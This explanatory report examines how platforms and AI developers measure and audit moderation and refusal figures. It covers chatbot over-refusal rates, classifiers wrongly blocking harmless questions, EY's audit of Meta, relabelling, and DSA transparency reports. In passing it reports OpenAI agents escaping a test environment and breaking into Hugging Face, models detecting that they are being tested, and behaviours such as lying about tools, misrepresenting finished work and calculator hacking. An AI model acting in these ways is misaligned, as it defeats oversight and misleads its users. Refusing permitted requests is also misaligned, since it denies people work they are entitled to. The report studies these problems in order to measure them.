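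The individual cases are more informative than the averages. For hate speech, Appeals Centre Europe overturned 35 of 77 removals and 1,006 of 1,433 decisions to leave a post up. Platforms were wrongly removing some posts and wrongly leaving others up under the same rule, and removing more or fewer posts would reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other.

### Refusals that nobody can appeal

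When a chatbot refuses a request, the user usually has no way to appeal and no record of a decision to contest. They can rephrase the request, give up or try another company's model, none of which sends the developer a complaint. Users also can't complain about restrictions they don't know exist, such as the limits on AI development requests that Anthropic at first planned to apply without telling users.

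OpenAI offers something a little closer to an appeal. It says that the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier safeguards and can get in the way of harmless users, who can retry the request on a less capable model. The number of retries would be worth publishing, but it would have the same weakness as the number of appeals, because someone with a harmful purpose may retry too and a frustrated researcher may leave without retrying.

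Developers therefore have to look for over-refusal themselves, by testing the model on permitted requests or by sampling real ones. OpenAI's main safety score can't reveal it, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra gives fewer unnecessary refusals and judgmental caveats than earlier models, but it presents the comparison in a chart and gives no rates in the text.

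Anthropic prints the numbers. For Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic tested harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It ran the tests both through its programming interface, with no added instructions, and in the Claude.ai app, where a standing set of instructions (the system prompt) tells the model how to behave:

| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests, interface | Over-refusal, interface | Harmless responses to harmful requests, app | Over-refusal, app |
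|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |

Without the added instructions, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests but had the lowest safety score of the four models, 94.67%. A reader who saw only one of these results would think it was either the best or the worst of the four. In the app, its failures on harmful requests fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, while over-refusal rose from zero to 0.34%. Anthropic says it grades responses to harmful requests strictly, so some of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail. The over-refusal test is more lenient because it counts only requests the model declined to engage with, so a vague or heavily hedged answer can pass.

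The choice of denominator matters as much here as it does for Meta. If the app received 100,000 requests on sensitive subjects, 100 of them harmful, the model would refuse about 340 of the harmless ones at the test rate of 0.34%. Even if it also refused all 100 harmful requests, 77% of its refusals would be mistakes. A developer could truthfully report either that the model wrongly refuses about one in 300 harmless requests or that about three in four of its refusals are wrong.

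These tests also leave out the classifiers that can block a request in the finished product, which may cause most wrongful refusals. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it acknowledged that its safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests. It gave 5% of sessions as the upper limit for how often they triggered. That is far above the model's over-refusal scores, although shares of sessions and of test prompts are not directly comparable. An outside test that month, the *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, found that the classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions, or 36%. The sample was small and spread evenly across subjects rather than matched to what people ask, so the result is weak evidence of how often the average user is wrongly blocked. But it shows that a product can often block harmless requests in some fields even when its model almost never refuses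 them in the developer's tests.

Anthropic's August update to its biology safeguards supports the same conclusion, since most of the earlier blocks were unnecessary by the new standard. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company still blocks work that could be used for both good and harm in fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic doesn't count these intended blocks as false positives.

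For cybersecurity, Anthropic has tried a measure closer to real use. It sampled cyber-related conversations with two older models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, and checked how many the new safeguards would block. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked far fewer than Fable 5's, though more than those of Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Developers could extend this method to every subject by also sampling the requests their products refuse and having people judge which ones the rules allowed. With a sample of 2,000 refused requests, they could estimate what share of refusals were wrongful to within about two percentage points. They could publish that figure beside the share of harmless requests refused.

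## Checking published figures from outside the company

A company can draw a good sample and still publish a wrong number, by accident or on purpose. Outsiders have four main ways to check, which differ in what they get to see:

| Check | What the outsider works from | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Review of methods** | Descriptions of how the company measures | A badly designed measure | Staff who don't follow the method |
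| **Examination of the calculation** | Records, software and controls | Lost data and wrong totals | Wrong labels and misleading measures |
| **Relabelling** | A sample of the content | Violations that reviewers missed | Anything the company left out of the sample |
| **Independent testing** | The product itself | Behaviour that contradicts the company's claims | How often real users encounter it |

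Leaked documents can reveal more than any of these, as Haugen's did, but nobody can schedule a leak.

### The advisory group Facebook set up

In 2018 Facebook asked seven academics, mostly from law, criminology and the social sciences, to judge whether its enforcement figures were accurate and meaningful. This Data Transparency Advisory Group released its report in May 2019. Princeton University's *Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group Releases Final Report* (2019) reports that the members received a fixed fee, paid in full before they began. The announcement doesn't name the payer, but it calls the arrangement standard for technology companies' scientific advisory boards, so the money almost certainly came from Facebook. A fee paid in advance can't depend on the conclusions, though members might still hope for more work.

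Facebook gave the group confidential details of how it wrote its policies, detected violations, and sampled and labelled content. Members saw more detailed breakdowns than the public did and could question the engineers and data scientists who produced the figures. They did not see user data or audit the data behind the figures. Facebook checked the report before publication, but only for information it had already defined as confidential.

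According to Plumb's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, the group was largely favourable. It found prevalence, content actioned and the proactive rate to be reasonable measures, and compared prevalence to the way the authorities measure crime. It also thought that Facebook had designed its checks on reviewers' accuracy well, "if executed as described". That condition matters because the members could judge whether Facebook's procedure was sensible but could not find out whether its staff followed it.

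Their 15 recommendations were more demanding than their verdict. Several of them anticipated later disputes:

| What the group asked for | Facebook's reply in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy rates for enforcement | It was looking for a measure that could cope with ambiguous content |
| The share of posts that break the rules, alongside the share of views | Interesting, but not a priority |
| Removals as a share of all violating content | It would look for ways to explain how removals and prevalence are related |
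| Prevalence for separate groups of users or places | Its sampling method might not allow this |
| Figures that account for changes in the rules | It agreed and was exploring how |
| The data behind prevalence, in anonymised or aggregated form | It was exploring public release or access by application |

Facebook's own advisers had asked for recall, the share of all violating content that is removed, two years before newspapers published the leaked estimates. Facebook replied that it couldn't work out the number of violating posts from a sample of views. A few posts attract most of the views, posts that nobody sees never enter the sample, and Facebook would miss quickly deleted posts unless it sampled continuously. These are good reasons not to use the existing sample, and they also support taking a second one. Facebook acknowledged that this would need a separate labelling effort.

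Partly because of the group's feedback, Facebook added data on appeals and restored content to its next report. The group had also asked it to report accuracy. Meta promised to do so in May 2022 and published its first precision figures in 2025, six years after the group's request.

Other outsiders wanted someone to examine the data itself. ADL called for externally verified figures after Facebook's third enforcement report. In December 2019, European academics advising Social Science One (2019), a project that arranges for researchers to study platform data, warned that all such research depends on trusting platforms to supply complete and accurate data. They considered independent auditors essential.

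### What EY's opinion covers

Facebook promised an independent audit of its enforcement figures in August 2020, chose the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) in May 2021, and published the result on 17 May 2022, according to updates in *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics* (Sarang, 2020). The audit covered one quarter, the last of 2021, and took 21 months from promise to publication.

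EY saw far more than the advisory group had. Sarang writes in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* that Meta gave EY the data and documents it asked for and access to dozens of employees. EY inspected records, recalculated figures and tested Meta's controls against the framework the company also uses for its financial reporting. Meta says that under one of these controls it computes each metric at least twice, with separate software, and investigates any difference above 0.1%. Under another, it checks that the systems that remove content agree with those that count removals. A check of that kind could have caught the logging error that distorted Facebook's figures in 2018 and 2019, but computing the total twice would have missed it if both programs read the same faulty log.

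EY concluded that the figures were "fairly stated, in all material respects", judged by the criteria that Meta's management had specified. In the document Meta published, EY expressly gives no opinion on Meta's rules or on whether the company had identified and labelled violations correctly. EY also gives no opinion on Meta's description of its methods, including its statement that at least two people label every item.

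Checking the calculation would not catch the labelling mistakes in the earlier example, where true prevalence was 0.05% but the measured figure was 0.145%. Meta's two programs would both get 0.145%. An auditor who repeated the calculation would also get that figure, and could correctly report that the company had followed its stated method.

The opinion also does not endorse the choice of measure. One figure EY examined was a proactive rate of 95.9% for hate speech on Facebook, which Meta described as an indicator of "how effectively we detected violations". EY could confirm that Meta had divided the right two numbers, but not that the result measures effectiveness. Readers may still trust Meta's claim more because an accounting firm has examined the number.

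EY also noted that Meta changes its definitions and methods from time to time and shows the effect only in the period of the change, so two quarterly figures could each be fairly stated and still not be comparable. An opinion of this kind can also make a reader fairly confident of a total without explaining it. In that quarter, Meta restored 54.1 million pieces of Facebook content that it had treated as spam, after only 21,600 appeals, and the opinion doesn't explain what went wrong.

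A prevalence figure can only be as accurate as the labels it is based on, and EY left the labeling to Meta. Even so, when Meta (2022) announced the result, it said that "No company should be grading their own homework" and presented EY's work as settling whether its figures were correct. It treated whether it used the right measures as a separate question.

### Relabelling a sample

Outsiders can check labels only by looking at the content. The Oversight Board recommended that Meta regularly examine a representative sample of its automated removals. Meta replied that it had done this or was already doing it, but published no evidence. An outside auditor could examine the content directly instead of relying on the company's word.

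Suppose a platform publishes a prevalence of 0.05%, based on a simple random sample of views. An auditor picks 1,000 of the sampled views that the company labelled clean, applies the same written rules, and finds five violations. That is 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 1.2%. The published figure excludes these missed violations, so the best estimate of true prevalence is about 0.55%, and the company's reviewers would have caught only about one violation in eleven. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because if only 0.05% of the views labelled clean were violations, the auditor would find five or more less than once in 5,000 attempts.

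The auditor can make mistakes too. An auditor who wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless items would find about five false "violations" in every 1,000. The auditor should therefore mix in items that the company labelled as violating, so that the people relabelling don't know which answer to expect. Experts should then examine every disagreement. With only five disputed items, the auditor and the company could discuss each one and publish their reasons.

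A sample of 1,000 is large enough to expose a serious error but too small to confirm a low figure. If the auditor found no violations, missed violations could still make up as much as 0.3% of the clean items, six times the published prevalence. To lower that limit to 0.05%, the auditor would have to check about 6,000 items and find no violations. Even if missed violations made up only 0.005% of the clean items, a sample of that size would have about a one in four chance of including at least one.

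The result also depends on who chooses the items. A company that hands over 1,000 examples can leave out the embarrassing ones, so it should fix the complete list of sampled views before the auditor picks from it at random. If the company oversampled risky content, the auditor has to apply the same weights, since five violations among the riskiest 1% of views would barely affect overall prevalence. Relabelling also tests only the content that the company sampled, so an auditor working from Meta's sample for late 2021 would have learned nothing about the parts of Facebook and Instagram that the sample left out.

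### What is harder and easier to check at an AI developer

The same audit would work on a sample of chatbot conversations, but privacy is a bigger obstacle. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers' plans, and removing names from a conversation does not always hide who wrote it.

Much of the traffic is also missing from the developer's own sample. Williams and colleagues excluded business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, software that uses the models through OpenAI's programming interface (API), the coding product Codex, temporary chats, employees' conversations and conversations with attached files. An auditor who relabelled their sample could test the AI grader but couldn't learn how the model behaves inside another company's product. If a developer doesn't keep a customer's conversations, nobody can relabel them later. The developer could run a classifier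 on each conversation as it happens and keep only the totals, but then no one could check the classifier's decisions.

Outside investigators also depend on the developer's permission. After OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. This was the only external investigation, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). The researchers could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. Facebook had given its advisory group more freedom to publish, withholding only what it had defined as confidential beforehand.

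Outsiders can't go back and see what Facebook showed its users last month, but they can send a chatbot a new prompt at any time. An outside tester could therefore measure how often Fable 5's classifier wrongly blocks requests. To check an over-refusal rate of 0.34%, a tester could send 10,000 permitted requests of the same kind and expect about 34 refusals, with a margin of about 11 either way. The tester would have to use the same version of the product, whether the app or the API.

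Experiments by Goyal and colleagues give some idea of how much access an auditor needs. They trained 1,650 small classifiers, then trained other models as auditors to estimate how differently each classifier treated two groups of people. More queries and larger auditing models improved the estimates more than access to the classifiers' internal workings did. But internal access was decisive when the auditors had to detect a developer who passed off the response to one input as the response to another. The results are only suggestive because these were small classifiers, not chatbots. They imply that outsiders can estimate a refusal rate with enough queries, but that an auditor who suspects the company of doctoring the answers needs access to the model's internal workings.

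Outside testers still face two problems. First, models often recognise test prompts. In two groups of alignment tests, Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 reasoned about being overseen or graded in 62% and 76% of samples, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. Second, outsiders don't know what real users ask, so they can measure how a model responds to a prompt but not how common that prompt is. Using real conversations that people have agreed to make public could help with both problems.

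### OpenAI's test of public conversations

WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, tested whether these conversations could reproduce the rates of bad behaviour in the company's production traffic. They had five OpenAI models each write a new final reply for about 100,000 of the conversations. GPT-5 Thinking then labelled the replies for 19 kinds of bad behaviour, and the researchers compared the resulting rates with those from at least about 200,000 production conversations per model.

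Estimates from WildChat separated common failures from rare ones well, across behaviours whose rates differed by a factor of about 10,000. Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, also showed up in WildChat at about the same rate as in production. 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate.

That range is still wide, since an estimate of 10 per 100,000 would be compatible with a production rate from about 1 to 110. If a developer published a rate of 10 and an outsider using WildChat got 30, the difference would not show that the published figure was wrong, but a result of 200 would need explaining. In the narrower comparison by Williams and colleagues, which covered three models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production conversations. Estimates from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models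 would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The estimates failed badly for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents, including lying about tools, promising to work in the background and misrepresenting finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these than for the other 13. But their average error across all eight kinds of misalignment, which include these six, is only 3.6, so the 37 probably reflects a few very large errors and a different way of averaging. The estimates for these six were poor because WildChat's users were mostly chatting. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

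Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When the grader couldn't see it, the average error for misalignment rose from 3.6 to 4.0. The error increased most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, probably because a model's doubts may appear only in its reasoning.

The comparison helps outsiders judge how far to trust a method they can use themselves. But they have to take the production rates on trust, because OpenAI supplied them and the same grader labelled both sets of replies. The comparison also covers only OpenAI's models, and the WildChat conversations came from older OpenAI models, so WildChat may be a worse guide to other companies' products. Those companies could run the same test on their own traffic and publish the errors. The results would be much more convincing if an auditor relabelled part of the production sample.

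Public conversations already allow comparisons that are impossible with any one company's private data. Sheahan and Carroll gave the same 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. They caution that both methods may be detecting ordinary failures, such as invented facts, rather than the rare and dangerous behaviour that Petri is meant to find.

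### The Illinois audit requirement

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should be able to define the measures themselves, instead of validating the ones a company has chosen. They also want each finding to lapse once the assumptions behind it stop being true, since an AI system can change within days. They describe four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two unachievable for now.

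Illinois will be the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California and New York regulate the same developers but don't require independent audits. A developer that fails to get audited faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

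The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies to hire an auditor every year if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The company chooses the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The public gets a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

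The audit would not normally cover the figures that developers publish about everyday use. It tests compliance with the section of the law on catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. That section requires a developer to publish a plan for managing such risks and to follow it. It doesn't mention refusal rates, flag rates, banned accounts or prevalence.

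The audit could cover some deployment figures indirectly. If a developer's plan relies on a classifier that is supposed to catch 95% of requests for help with biological weapons, and commits the developer to checking that rate every month, the auditor would have to establish whether the developer had done the checks. The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, so the audit would also cover a published claim that the classifier catches 95%. But the law doesn't require the auditor to repeat the measurement. An auditor could review the developer's records and internal controls, much as EY did at Meta, without relabelling any conversations.

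## Filing moderation figures under the Digital Services Act

Germany required platforms to publish moderation figures before the EU did, and a dispute soon followed over which complaints a company had to count. Its Network Enforcement Act of 2017 made large social networks report twice a year on complaints about illegal content. In July 2019 the Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for leaving many of those complaints out of its report for the first half of 2018. Facebook had counted complaints sent through a special form for the Act but omitted many that users sent through its ordinary reporting tools.

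The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) goes much further by prescribing the format of the reports and adding a public database of individual decisions, yearly audits and data access for researchers. But the first reports in the new format, which the largest platforms published in February 2026, contain many figures that readers can't compare.

### What the DSA requires

| Duty | Articles | Which services | When |
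|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | 15 and 24 | All except micro and small companies | Every year |
| Fuller transparency report | 42 | Very large platforms and search engines | Every six months |
| Statement of reasons | 17 and 24(5) | Services that host users' content | After each restriction |
| Independent audit | 37 | Very large platforms and search engines | Every year |
| Data access for researchers | 40 | Very large platforms and search engines | On request |

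The yearly reports began in February 2024. A company has to count the orders it received from authorities, the notices of illegal content it received, the restrictions it imposed on its own initiative, and the complaints about its decisions. It also has to give "indicators of the accuracy" and the possible error rate of its automated moderation. Very large services, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. They also report how many moderators they have, what languages those moderators speak, and how many users they have in each country.

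A statement of reasons tells a user what the platform restricted and which law or rule it relied on. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, platforms also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database that the Commission has run since September 2023. The database lists individual decisions and the reports give totals, so an outsider can add up the decisions and compare the result with the reported totals.

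The DSA also raises the question of which complaints to count, which got Facebook into trouble in Germany. A complaint counts as a notice only if it arrives through the channel for reporting illegal content that Article 16 requires. If a user reports a video for breaking the platform's own rules and the platform removes it, the removal counts as an own-initiative action. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) discloses that its own-initiative figures include responses to such reports. The share of actions taken on a platform's own initiative is therefore not a proactive rate, although readers could easily mistake it for one.

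### What the templates standardise

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets the reporting templates, which apply from July 2025. Very large services report on January to June and July to December, and other services report on the calendar year. All must publish their reports in a machine-readable format within two months of the end of each period. Smaller services' first full-year reports on the new templates will cover 2026 and are due by the end of February 2027.

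Companies sort violations into the same 15 categories, from self-harm to scams, with standard subcategories. The instructions also set counting rules that platforms used to decide for themselves. Two notices about the same video count as two notices, while a single notice that lists ten posts counts as one notice and ten items. Companies report median times in hours, and they count a moderator who speaks three languages under each language but only once in the total.

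The rules on corrections are better than most companies' own practice. A company may publish a new version of a report to fix a mistake or apply a new method, but it must mark the version and keep every earlier one public for at least five years. It must also describe any substantive change in how it calculates or defines its figures. Under a rule like that, OpenAI would have had to mark its corrected HealthBench scores as a new version and keep the mistaken ones public. But the Regulation does not require a company to score one sample under both the old and new definitions, so readers may learn that there was a break in the series but not how large it was.

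### What the templates leave to the company

Before the templates, each of Google's services chose its own indicator of accuracy. For the first half of 2025, Google gave these, among others:

| Service | Indicator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maps | Correct automated decisions, in a random sample of user contributions | 88% |
| Search | Typical precision of processes that detect webspam | About 99% |
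| Play | Automated actions on apps reversed after a developer's appeal | Under 1% |
| Shopping | Automated actions overturned after an appeal | Under 0.05% |
| YouTube | Share of views that went to violating videos, April to June | 0.14% to 0.15% |

Nobody could rank the five services from these numbers. Shopping's figure is low mainly because merchants rarely appealed. Of the appeals Google closed in the period, 71% succeeded. YouTube's figure measures prevalence, which Google presented as a good sign of how well its automated systems protect users.

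The Maps figure was the most useful of them. Google reported that people had checked a random sample, and it gave a 95% confidence interval of 81% to 92%, which implies a sample of only about 130 contributions. Google also published a result for each language, and the small samples were enough to show a real difference between English, with 93% accuracy (87% to 96%), and Maltese, with 72% (64% to 79%).

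The new template replaces this variety with three standard measures: accuracy, precision and recall. However, the instructions for this section give no formulas or sampling rule. A company can sample all posts or only those its software flagged. It can count items or views, let its own reviewers decide which labels are right, and omit the confidence interval. It must describe its method in a free-text field, so a careful reader may learn what it did, but an automated comparison of the files will cover only the numbers.

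The wording adds to the difficulty, because the Commission asks for all three measures "for automatically removed content". Read literally, that makes recall and accuracy pointless. A sample of only removed posts has no missed violations, so recall is always 100% and accuracy is the same as precision. To measure recall, a company has to include posts that its software left up, and the template does not specify which ones.

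None of the DSA's reporting articles mentions prevalence. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy attributes this omission to how the Commission chose its measures. In a 2020 consultation, it gave companies a list of figures and asked which they already published voluntarily. The final law contained a very similar list, almost entirely of counts. Davy argues the DSA should have required precision, recall and prevalence instead.

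This is right about the articles but overlooks part of the templates. They have fields for precision and recall, and the instructions for the written part require a company to give "a measure of exposure" to forbidden content, such as its share of all views. Where applicable, the company must also estimate how many views such content gets before anyone acts on it. Both figures go in a text box of at most 5,000 characters, with no standard unit or breakdown by type of violation, and a company can meet the requirement with one worldwide percentage.

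### The first reports compared with the database

In March 2026 the European Commission announced in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) that people could now easily compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms and check the reports against the database at scale. Two months later, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci published such a check in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026). They compared the reports of eight large social media platforms for July to December 2025 with all 630 million statements of reasons that those platforms sent to the database in the same months.

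The largest group of actions in the reports consists of those that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules. For these, the two sources should roughly agree:

| | Actions in the report | Statements in the database | Report ÷ database |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, user content | 29.95 million | 0.17 million | 179 |
| Snapchat | 19.79 million | 0.69 million | 29 |
| LinkedIn | 4.01 million | 0.15 million | 27 |
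| TikTok | 258.69 million | 169.18 million | 1.5 |
| Pinterest | 184.34 million | 168.57 million | 1.1 |
| Instagram | 55.92 million | 53.09 million | 1.1 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.25 million | 48.98 million | 1.0 |
| Facebook | 171.81 million | 183.87 million | 0.9 |
| X | 20.87 million | None | – |

The gap was visible only because YouTube reported advertisements separately from user content, a split the template does not provide for. A combined report would have shown 78.2 million actions against 49.2 million statements, a ratio of 1.6, and the missing statements about users' videos and comments would have looked like a moderate discrepancy.

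Part of the gap may be lawful. Article 17 doesn't require a statement of reasons for deceptive high-volume commercial content, which includes much spam, so a platform that mostly removes spam could report millions of actions and send few statements. Trujillo and colleagues don't estimate how much of the gap this exemption explains. They suspect separate teams or systems within a company produce the two sets of figures and interpret the same rules differently.

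Mixing up notices and own-initiative actions doesn't fully explain the gap between Snapchat's report and the database. Snapchat sent 1.76 million statements about actions that followed Article 16 notices, but its report lists only 2,961 such actions. Even if all 1.76 million were really own-initiative actions under the wrong label, the database would contain 2.45 million own-initiative statements, an eighth of the number of own-initiative actions in the report.

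Late statements don't explain much of the gap either. TikTok's statements fell short of its report by more than a third. It sent none on 36 days, and the median delay between its decisions and its statements was 17.6 days. A delay of that length would push about a tenth of a half-year's statements into the next period, but delayed statements about decisions from late June would replace many of them. X sent almost no statements for the first 56 days and then took a median of 30.9 days, although the DSA requires platforms to submit statements "without undue delay".

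Sources with similar totals can still differ in the details. YouTube's two counts of actions on advertisements differ by less than 2%, but the two sources give very different figures for how many of those actions were automated. Facebook and Instagram report extensive automated moderation, yet they marked no statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all its statements as involving no automation, although they concerned posts it had restricted on the day they appeared.

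Some user numbers also look doubtful, which matters because they determine which services count as "very large". YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands. That is 1.65 times the deliberately generous upper limit that Trujillo and colleagues calculated by adding up the country's residents, businesses and monthly foreign tourists.

They also scored each platform from 1 to 5 on how well it had followed the rules. X received 1.00 for its database records and 4.67 for its report, the same report score as Facebook and Instagram. YouTube's report scored lowest, at 3.50. These scores rest partly on judgement, and some seem generous. YouTube, for example, got 4 out of 5 for the consistency of its database records despite the 179-fold gap. The scores also measure how well a company filled in the forms, so a company could score well even if its numbers were wrong.

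Software could have caught some of the mistakes. X reported slightly more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total, and TikTok used country codes instead of language codes for seven languages. Trujillo and colleagues recommend that every file pass an automatic check before publication. This would prevent such errors, but readers still wouldn't know what sample an accuracy figure was based on.

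### YouTube's accuracy of 98.92%

YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.9892, a precision of 0.8635 and a recall of 0.0015 for automated moderation of user content. The recall figure means that the software caught 0.15% of violations, or about one in 670, even though the accuracy looks excellent.

If all three came from one sample, they are enough to work out how much of it broke the rules:

Share that broke the rules = (1 − accuracy) ÷ (1 − 2 × recall + recall ÷ precision)

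The top line is the share of all decisions that were wrong. The bottom line is the number of wrong decisions, both missed violations and mistaken removals, for each item that broke the rules. For YouTube this gives 0.0108 ÷ 0.9987, or about 1.08%. In a sample of 10 million items, the result would look like this:

| | Breaks the rules | Allowed by the rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Software acted** | 162 | 26 |
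| **Software did not act** | 107,975 | 9,891,837 |

The software made the right decision on 9,891,999 of the 10 million items, or 98.92%. A system that never acted on anything would have been right about the 9,891,863 allowed items, also 98.92%. The difference is only 136 items in 10 million, so the accuracy rate is no evidence that the software acted on anything.

YouTube probably didn't use one sample, though. With 188 actions in 10 million items, a random sample of 100,000 would contain about two, far too few to measure precision. Estimating precision from a separate sample of removals would have been much easier, and if YouTube did that, the 1.08% may be wrong too. In the section on automated moderation, YouTube also gave ranges where the form calls for single values, so four decimal places probably make the figures look more exact than they are.

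Trujillo and colleagues report the recall figure without explaining it, and a rough calculation suggests that it doesn't mean what it seems to. Suppose software alone took 10 million of YouTube's 29.95 million own-initiative actions, a third of the total. At the reported precision, 8.6 million of them were correct. If those were only 0.15% of all violations, users would have posted an implausibly high 5.8 billion violating items in six months, or 12 for each of YouTube's 479 million monthly users in the EU.

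A narrower definition is more likely. Google wrote in 2025 that automated systems first detect the vast majority of the content that YouTube acts on, and that moderators may then confirm the decision. If YouTube counted a violation as caught only when a particular system removed it without human help, recall could be tiny even though the whole process caught far more. Anyone who quoted that recall figure as the share of bad videos that YouTube catches would repeat the mistake that readers made with Facebook's proactive rate, except that this time the mistake would make the company look worse.

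### Nine sets of figures from very different samples

The same formula shows how differently the platforms must have drawn their samples. The last column assumes that each platform calculated its three figures from one sample, and gives a range where rounding makes a large difference:

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Share of the sample that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | At most about 1% |
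| YouTube, user content | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | At most about 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3% to 11% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.70% | 96.27% | 99.96% | 59% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 63% to 86% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

A random sample of what people post on TikTok can't be 96% forbidden content. If the figures do share a sample, TikTok must have drawn it from videos already flagged as suspicious. Recall of 93.8% would then mean that the software caught 93.8% of the violations in that group, and it would tell us nothing about violations outside it. Facebook's software could be better than TikTok's despite its much lower recall of 52%, if that figure covers all content, because finding violations among posts that nobody has flagged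 is harder.

Accuracy is also a poor measure when almost all the items in a sample are violations. In a sample like TikTok's, a system that removed everything would be 96% accurate, which is higher than the reported 91.8%. Violations are rare on Facebook, so it could round its accuracy up to 100% even though its software missed almost half of them.

Snapchat's figures for accuracy, precision and recall can't all come from the same sample. With a precision of 94% and a recall of 95%, accuracy would be at least about 89%, whatever share of the items broke the rules, but Snapchat reported a lower figure. It may have averaged results from several systems or countries, or measured each figure on different content. Either could be reasonable, but readers then can't combine the three figures or compare them with another platform's.

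The breakdown by language is patchy as well. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of its content, much of which contains no language. Results by country are a weak substitute, because a system that fails on Arabic or Turkish posts in Germany could still do well on content in Germany as a whole.

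### Audits and researcher access

The DSA gives outsiders more than the figures to examine. Every very large service must pay for an independent audit each year. Within three months of receiving the auditor's report, it must publish that report and its own assessment of the risks its service creates. It must also say whether and how it will follow the auditor's recommendations. Zornetta (2026) considers the audits one of the DSA's most significant innovations, because nobody could verify the platforms' voluntary reports.

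How much an audit verifies depends on the standard the auditor applies. EY, which had examined Meta's enforcement figures, also audits Google's services under the DSA. In the second-round audit report on the Play store, completed in August 2025, Google (2025) lists among its own responsibilities "making legal interpretations and developing operational benchmarks, as needed". The DSA requires "indicators of accuracy" without defining them, so the company has to decide what would satisfy the law before the auditor can test whether it complied. If a company's benchmark is that it publishes an indicator and describes the method, an auditor could approve a recall figure of 0.15% without labelling any videos. Davy found that the first DSA audit reports barely addressed how to measure whether moderation works.

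In principle, Article 40 also lets researchers request a platform's internal data to study systemic risks in the EU, or how well the platform's measures reduce those risks. A national regulator must first approve the researchers, who have to belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, be able to keep the data secure and commit to publishing their results free of charge. They may have to work with sensitive data inside a secure environment.

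*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) proposed two checks that build on this. The first compares reports with the database, as Trujillo and colleagues later did. It can show that two figures disagree but not which one is wrong, because the company supplied both. In the second, researchers use Article 40 to obtain the moderated content, reconstruct the statement of reasons that each item should have had, and compare it with the one in the database. This could reveal actions that a platform never recorded, or recorded under the wrong heading.

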